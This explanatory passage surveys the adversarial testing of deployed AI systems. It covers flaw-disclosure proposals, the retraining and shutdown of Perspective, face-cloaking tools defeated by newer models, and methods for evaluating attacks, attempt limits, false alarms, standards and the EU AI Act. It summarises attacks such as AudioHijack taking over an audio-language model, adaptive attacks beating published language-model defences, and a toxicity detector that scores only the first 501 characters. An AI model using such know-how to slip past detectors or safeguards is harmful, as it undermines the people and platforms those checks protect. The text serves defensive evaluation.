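Longpre and Appel presented their 2025 proposals on behalf of 34 researchers in computing, law and other fields. Besides safe harbours, they want a standard report covering the system, the time of the test, the flaw and how to reproduce it. The report should also include how often any unwanted output occurs, so that readers don't mistake one lucky attempt for a reliable attack. A coordination centre would send the report to every affected company and set a period of secrecy while those companies work on a fix.

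The centre matters because an attack on one system can work on others. A flaw in an audio encoder, for example, may affect every product that uses it, but the researcher may not know which products those are. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Their tool, FLARE-AI, produces one report for all of them from as few as six required answers. When they released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It covers general-purpose AI systems, so someone who finds a flaw in a specialised face check may still have to contact the vendor directly.

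### What vendors did with the reports

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. The vendor decides how to use that time, and vendors responded differently to attacks on liveness services and voice agents.

The liveness vendors confirmed Li and colleagues' findings. Microsoft announced no change to its audio-language model after AudioHijack took it over, and left further protection to developers.

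One likely reason for the difference is that a liveness check has a single purpose, so a vendor can hardly deny that accepting a deepfake is a failure. The maker of a general model can argue that the surrounding application should have blocked the harmful action. That argument is reasonable if the application has such a safeguard, but testing the model alone can't show whether it does.

Someone has to repeat the attack on the changed system to show that a fix works, so even the liveness vendors' confirmation is not evidence of one. Researchers repeated an attack on Magika, Google's file-type model, and found that the hardened version required far more altered bytes. The liveness study identified its main vendors only by codes. This spared them embarrassment and gave criminals less help, but a bank could not check whether its own supplier had failed.

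### One test, one version

A test's findings apply to the version that was running at the time. If an attack fails a year later, an outsider usually can't tell whether the vendor fixed the weakness or changed something else that happened to stop the attack. A slightly different attack might still work.

Services can also change without notice during a large study, such as the 2025 audit of five moderation services, which took six months. One product name can cover several versions at once. When Perspective was introducing its new model in 2022, the German service still ran on the old one.

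Findings about hardware tend to stay true longer than findings about a particular model. The 2017 ultrasound attack still worked on a Doubao phone in 2026, probably because it exploits the microphone, which a software update cannot replace. A misspelling that fools a text model may stop working when the vendor retrains the model.

### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Perspective illustrates the harm such changes can do, because so many researchers relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 mainly evaluated it as a detector or compared it with others. Another 50 used its scores to measure abuse in online discussions, 61 to evaluate language models or their prompts, and 29 to filter the text used to train such models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

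So 140 of these papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument, and Jigsaw could change it at any time. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not stay on an older version, and there was no public list of changes. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and warned that it could not announce all of them.

A 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Although the wording was the same, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies that the earlier version had flagged about 20,000.

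The retraining also affected comparisons between language models. If Perspective had become more lenient towards a kind of text, a model scored after the change would look safer than one scored before it, even if both had written the same sentences. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a well-known benchmark, the ranking changed. Readers of the original ranking could not have known that it depended on the date of the test.

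Some of Perspective's behaviour was undocumented. In 2023, outside researchers reported that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An insult after that point would not have affected the score, so an attacker would not have needed to misspell it.

Using the same tool for filtering and evaluation could also hide the tool's errors. Perspective tended to flag harmless African-American English as toxic, so a developer who filtered training text with it would remove some of that language, and the resulting model would learn less of it. If the developer then evaluated the model with Perspective, the model could score well for avoiding harmless language that Perspective wrongly flagged.

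Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their detectors. The long list of faults therefore isn't evidence that Perspective was worse than its competitors.

### After 31 December 2026

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and that it will not help users move to another. It accepted access requests only until February 2026, so researchers without access by then lost their chance well before the closure.

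After that date, nobody can repeat an experiment on Perspective, including the 2017 test with misspelled insults. If two papers report different results for the same kind of text, researchers can't query the detector again to check which is right.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Future researchers can use them to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. The scores show only how Perspective behaved when they were collected, after years of retraining.

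The archive has no scores for new spellings. A researcher could train a surrogate model on the archived scores, and it would probably agree with Perspective on most ordinary texts. But attackers look for unusual inputs on which a detector fails, and the surrogate is probably least reliable on those. An attack that fools the surrogate would no longer be evidence about Perspective, because nobody could check it on the original.

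Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. Researchers could then repeat old tests on the model and try new ones. Otherwise, they may replace it with another model that the provider can change. OpenAI's free moderation service, for instance, uses a model name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

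### Photographs that cannot be changed

For most attacks in this field, updating a system can only help its defender, but it can harm people who use photo cloaking to protect themselves. A cloaking tool makes faint changes to a person's photographs before they post them online. If a company uses these photographs to build a face recognition system, the system should fail to recognise the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera.

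Two such tools are Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times. Both use surrogate models to compute adversarial changes to a photograph, which move its feature vector away from where it would normally be. When a face recognition system later searches for the stored vector closest to that of an unaltered picture of the same person, it should find someone else's.

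Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, they cloaked all the stored pictures of that person, then tried to recognise the person in other, unaltered pictures. Both tools worked against an older model called WebFace, which misidentified people 8% of the time without protection and 55% to 77% of the time when their stored pictures were cloaked.

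They did much worse against other models:

| Tool | Effective against | Ineffective against |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, July 2020 version | WebFace, on which it was computed | All the other models tested |
| Fawkes, April 2021 version | Several established models, with 100% errors on its own surrogate | MagFace and an adapted CLIP model |
| LowKey, January 2021 | Established models and MagFace | The adapted CLIP model |

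MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers adapted to faces. They knew of no face recognition product built on it, so LowKey's failure against CLIP indicated what a future system could do but was not evidence about one in use. CLIP was also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and someone could have designed a new cloak for it.

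A new cloak would not protect photographs that a company has already collected. Suppose someone posts cloaked photographs in 2020 and switches to a better tool in 2021. If a company finds a model in 2022 that resists the 2020 cloak, it can use the older photographs and ignore the newer ones. The older photographs remain useful because faces change slowly, and a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. In the experiment, half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one. The new cloak had previously fooled the model every time, but with this mixture the model made errors only 6% of the time.

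Because the cloaking tools are public, a company can work around them without waiting for a better model. It can run the tools on a collection of known faces and train a model to treat the original and cloaked versions as the same person. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the model recognised people with cloaked pictures as accurately as everyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked pictures. Protection can also drop sharply if a person has even one uncloaked picture online, perhaps posted by a friend.

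Someone wearing adversarial glasses has an advantage over someone posting a cloaked photograph, because the recogniser is already in place and the wearer can adapt the pattern to it. The person posting the photograph must do so before the company chooses its model, and may never find out whether the cloak worked.

The tests used carefully prepared pictures and only one cloaked person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in a real collection. But the argument about timing does not depend on the exact error rates. A cloak might still work against a company that never updates its model, though users cannot know which companies those are. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that people who trust a cloak may post photographs they would otherwise keep private. They call for laws that restrict face recognition, because a law can still apply to photographs a company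 has already collected.

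## How should a deployed system be tested?

A company that tests its own product needs no outside permission, knows which version is running and can repeat the test after every update, but it still has to decide what to try. Developers usually measure a model's errors on data they set aside during development, which works if future inputs resemble that data. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out that an attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. They recommend simulating attacks before release.

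Testing more random inputs is no substitute for deliberately searching for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it.

### Describe the attacker

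Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability includes how many inputs the attacker controls and how far they can change them. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same three in their 2019 guide, because nobody can check a claim that a system is secure without knowing which attackers the designers considered. For a deployed system, the description also needs to state how much money and time the attacker has and how many attempts they get. A bank might test its face check against a fraudster who has bought the $555 black-market kit of photographs, software and a modified phone, and gets three attempts per account.

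Testing a range of budgets is better than testing a single one. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, all eight did about equally well. The researchers then altered every spam message by disguising words typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail, using full knowledge of each filter to pick the words that mattered most. One filter withstood this clearly better than the others, but at 50 changed words every filter let all the spam through. Testing only with no changes, or only with 50, would have missed this difference between the filters.

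Researchers disagree about how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who knows how the defence works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer assumptions that fit real attackers. For example, a social media site might ban people the first time they upload a pornographic picture, so an attacker may get very few queries.

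A company can test with a realistic attacker to estimate what will happen in use. It can also run a white-box test to estimate what would happen if the system's internals leaked, or if they had been public all along, as they were for the file-type model in Gmail.

### Test the whole chain

Biggio and colleagues also examined a biometric system that combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. People commonly believed that the combination was safer than either matcher alone, because an impostor would have to fake both. They used stored similarity scores from 517 people and chose a threshold at which the system accepted 90% of genuine attempts and 0.1% of impostors. Biggio and colleagues then simulated a perfect copy of either the face or the fingerprint by giving the impostor a genuine score for it.

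The system accepted 10% of impostors who used a copied face and about 70% of those who used a copied fingerprint. It multiplied the evidence from the two matchers, so an excellent fingerprint match could outweigh a poor face match. Testing each matcher separately would not have revealed this. The figures are pessimistic because the simulation assumed perfect fakes, which are seldom achieved in practice, and included no liveness check.

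A tester with access to the internals should also record what reaches each stage. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a video model can miss a harmful scene: the sampler may never select the harmful frames (omission), or it may select them but later processing loses the evidence (suppression). Both produce the same wrong answer, so an outsider may be unable to tell which occurred, but a tester can find out from a log of the sampled frames. The two failures need different remedies, because sampling more frames does not stop the model from discarding evidence later.

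Testing the whole system can also show that a problem is better fixed outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that notifies its user of every command.

### Include the people who see or hear the input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what human observers will tolerate. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture in obvious ways, because the viewers want to watch and will put up with it. A person on a blocklist who has to walk past guards needs a disguise that looks ordinary, but it doesn't have to resemble their own face. A thief with a stolen phone has no observer to fool. The researchers found no real product where an attacker would be limited to changes nobody would notice, although many papers on defences assumed this limit.

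A numerical distance between the original and altered inputs cannot replace these observers. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel usually gives a large distance, though people would hardly notice the change. The tester therefore needs participants who do not know in advance what the input contains, unlike the researchers who misjudged the distorted "Call 911" command.

Participants should hear or see the input once, in a setting like the one where customers use the product. The tester should ask whether participants noticed anything odd before asking about a hidden command or insult. For abusive comments, the tester should instead check that readers still understand the abuse.

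### Try simple changes first

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences against computed changes to inputs make this attack easier because they increase the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

The next step is to test changes that need no knowledge of the model, such as noise, rotation, a misspelling or a recording of a screen. Gilmer and colleagues tried two such changes on a well-known model for reading handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break its defence while following a rule that limited the change to each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the rule and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. People could still read the digits, but it took a median of only six queries to cause an error. When they altered only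 the background, the defence failed on every digit.

A company that finds such a weakness should fix it before paying for more elaborate tests. If random lines defeat a system, the company will learn little more from a computed attack.

### Attack the defence itself

If simple changes fail, the next step is an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues say that existing attack programs with their standard settings are not enough, because the programs' designers tuned them against older defences. The tester should work out why the defence stops known attacks and then change the attack to get around it. A small change may be enough. AudioHijack got many more recordings past the best detector in the study by lowering a single setting.

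The same problem affects language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.

An attack can also fail because the tester made a mistake. The 2019 guide lists several checks for this:

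- The attack should succeed more often when the tester allows larger changes, and always succeed when the changes are large enough.
- An attacker with full knowledge should do better than one with none.
- Computed changes should do better than random noise of the same size.

If a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one, the search for an attack has probably got stuck, and the defence may be weaker than it looks. This check suits a tester who has the model. An outsider who computes changes on a surrogate model can't rely on it, because random changes sometimes fooled commercial image services more often than computed ones did.

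Testers should count an input as vulnerable if any of the attacks they try succeeds on it. Suppose one attack works on 40 of 100 recordings and another works on a different 40. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on 80 of the recordings.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

Most studies report how often a single try succeeds, but many systems allow several. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

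> P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One researcher in printed glasses passed as Clive Owen in 16.13% of photographs when the face recognition model had no threshold. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 41% after three attempts (1 − 0.8387³) and about 83% after ten. The attack is therefore a serious threat to a system that allows ten attempts, even though it fails about five times out of six.

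The starting figure is uncertain. It is consistent with 5 successes in 31 photographs, a result that true rates from about 5% to 34% could plausibly produce. The chance of success within three tries could therefore be from about 15% to 70%.

The tries may also not be independent. All the photographs came from one session, with the same man, glasses and lighting, so whatever made one attempt fail may make the next one fail too. In an extreme case, the glasses might always work on one day in six and never on the other five. The average success rate would still be about 16%, but ten tries on the same day would be no better than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure, like those who used Face++ scores to improve their glasses, can do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore record the order of the attempts and report how many people got in within three or ten tries,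 as well as the average for single tries.

A limit of three attempts would reduce the attacker's chance of success in this example from 83% to 41%. It need not block many genuine users. If the system accepts them 92% of the time and their attempts are independent, only about one in 2,000 will fail three times in a row. In practice more will, because someone with a poor camera may fail every time.

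Limits on attempts per account do little against an attacker with many accounts. Ten accounts with three attempts each give 30 tries, and at 16.13% per try the chance of getting into at least one account is 99.5%. The operator would also have to count attempts per phone or network connection, but an attacker can change either. Someone might use up a customer's attempts to lock the customer out. Limits are also hard to apply to a voice assistant, which cannot easily distinguish a failed hidden command from background noise.

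### How many alarms are false?

When the language model in a voice agent checked its own replies for signs of AudioHijack, it caught 28% of the attacks and flagged 4% of harmless recordings. Suppose that an operator uses this check where one clip in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 clips, the numbers would be:

| | Hostile clips | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 28 | 3,996 |
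| Not flagged | 72 | 95,904 |

Only 28 of the 4,024 alarms, or about 0.7%, are correct. A reviewer would examine about 144 clips for each attack found, and 72 attacks would go undetected. This assumes that one in 1,000 clips is an attack. If attacks are rarer, a smaller share of the alarms will be correct.

A detector can look much better in a test than in deployment because tests usually contain a larger share of attacks. The best detector tested against AudioHijack caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If half the test recordings were hostile, it flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only one clip in 1,000 were hostile, about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

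For half of the self-check's alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless clip in 3,600. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run more than 10,000 harmless clips without a false alarm. The defence against instructions played over the user's voice was tested on 400 harmless requests.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does next. Users may accept false alarms in 4% of cases if the assistant only asks for confirmation before it sends an email. They are less likely to accept that rate if the system deletes their recording. The 2019 guide recommends a curve that shows, for every threshold, how many attacks the system catches and how many harmless inputs it rejects. An operator can then choose a threshold that suits the action.

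Even a defence that raises no alarms can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of one undefended image model and two defended ones. One defended model was the best choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks, and the other was not the best choice at any attack rate.

### Repeat the test after an update

A company should keep the inputs that fooled an earlier version, but replaying them is a weak test. A retrained model may resist all the old recordings and still be just as vulnerable to new ones, as the failed transfers between copies of DeepSpeech suggest. The tester has to search for new attacks on the new version.

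Repeating a test is much easier if the previous tester saved the attack program as well as its results. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code and the exact model they tested. They report that the researchers who examined one set of published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A company can avoid this rebuilding by storing the attack program, model version, threshold and date together.

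The system also needs a new test when something outside the model changes. A different microphone may respond to ultrasound, and a lower frame rate may let a harmful scene fit between the frames the system analyzes. If a developer connects an assistant to the user's email, an attack that used to produce only a strange reply may be able to send messages.

### What biometric testing has already settled

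Makers of liveness checks have an international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines two error rates:

> APCER = attacks of one kind classified as genuine / all attacks of that kind
>
> BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks / all genuine attempts

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. A tester has to report both, because a check that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%.

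The tester calculates APCER separately for each kind of attack, because an attacker who knows which kind works best will use it. Suppose a system rejects all of 100 printed photographs but accepts 5 of 10 masks. Its error rate across all attacks is only 4.5%, but its APCER for masks is 50%.

In 2023, NIST published a test of 82 algorithms designed to detect presentation attacks in pictures and video. No algorithm was good at detecting all nine kinds of attack in the test. NIST ran the software on stored files, which makes it possible to compare many algorithms but leaves out the camera and the user. The Department of Homeland Security includes both by having hundreds of volunteers use complete systems, which is much more expensive.

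ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks at the sensor, not feed injection. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from 2024, covers injection, and ISO has been preparing an international standard. A laboratory testing for injection has to vary both the injection method, such as a virtual camera, and the injected material, such as a deepfake. A product that blocks one virtual camera may still accept the same video from a modified phone.

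ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark, and the laboratory chooses the attacks. A vendor's statement that a laboratory tested its product to the standard therefore means little without the error rates and a list of the attacks.

There appears to be no comparable standard for hidden voice commands, toxicity detectors or video labelling. The biometric standard can apply to speaker verification, but not to whether a device obeys a command that its owner can't hear. Researchers have had to define success themselves. Their definitions range from one working recording out of ten to four commands recognised three times in a row, so readers can't rank these attacks by success rate.

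Text and video also lack an agreed list of attacks and agreed test inputs, which helps explain why two studies in 2026 disagreed so widely about the same misspelling program. Tests of video models often leave out harmless videos, so they cannot measure false alarms. Evaluators could report a separate error rate for each kind of attack, always together with false alarms, without any new technology.

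### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers will also have to take measures against attacks on the model, explicitly including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

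These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

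Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. A provider preparing for Article 15 must therefore largely design its own tests.

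Many of the systems that researchers have attacked will fall outside Article 15. Annex III's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a bank's selfie check. Voice assistants, comment filters and video labelling services are not themselves on the list, though using one for a listed purpose could make it high-risk. The Act also covers providers from outside the EU that sell in the EU, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

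The Act also supports repeated testing to some extent. Providers of high-risk systems must still keep a plan for monitoring them after release, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan, but it must publish guidance with a sample plan by 2 September 2027. Monitoring can reveal attacks that someone notices, but it does not replace a new search for attacks after an update.

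The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST in 2025 classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life. A tester can use it to check for forgotten kinds of attack, but it sets no required error rates and creates no legal duty in the United States. NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

### Cost, secrecy and tests that become targets

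The most practical objection is cost. People are still the best at getting around language models' defences, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recruited more than 500 through an online competition, which few companies could do after every update. For physical attacks, Tong and colleagues recommend adding glasses or masks to digital pictures, which is much faster than making and photographing real ones. A digital attacker has fewer constraints than someone wearing real glasses, so the simulation tends to overstate the danger. A company can use it to find weak points, then run physical tests only on those.

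A company can also spend less on testing where an attack would do little harm. A voice assistant that only plays music hardly needs to be tested with adaptive attacks by specialists. An assistant that can unlock a door needs such testing much more, because a burglar may need only one successful attack.

Companies may also object that describing their defences helps attackers. The 2019 guide accepts secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out through queries. A video service that picks new random frames for each upload meets both conditions, whereas a fixed sampling schedule, such as the one researchers worked out for Google's service, meets neither very well. A company can therefore publish its method and error rates while withholding the files that currently work as attacks.

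The hardest objection to answer is that developers may optimise for the test. Gilmer and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Researchers originally limited how much each pixel could change because this made a simple practice problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best defences were optimised directly for that limit and did not generalise. Checklists carry a similar risk, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on theirs.

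Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some kinds of input changes out of the training data and using them only for testing. The tester of a comment filter might let developers train on swapped letters and inserted dots but hold back look-alike characters. This works only while the developers don't know what the tester is holding back, but outsiders can't verify results from secret inputs. A testing body could publish each set of inputs once it has prepared a replacement, so others can check the old results without making the next test predictable.
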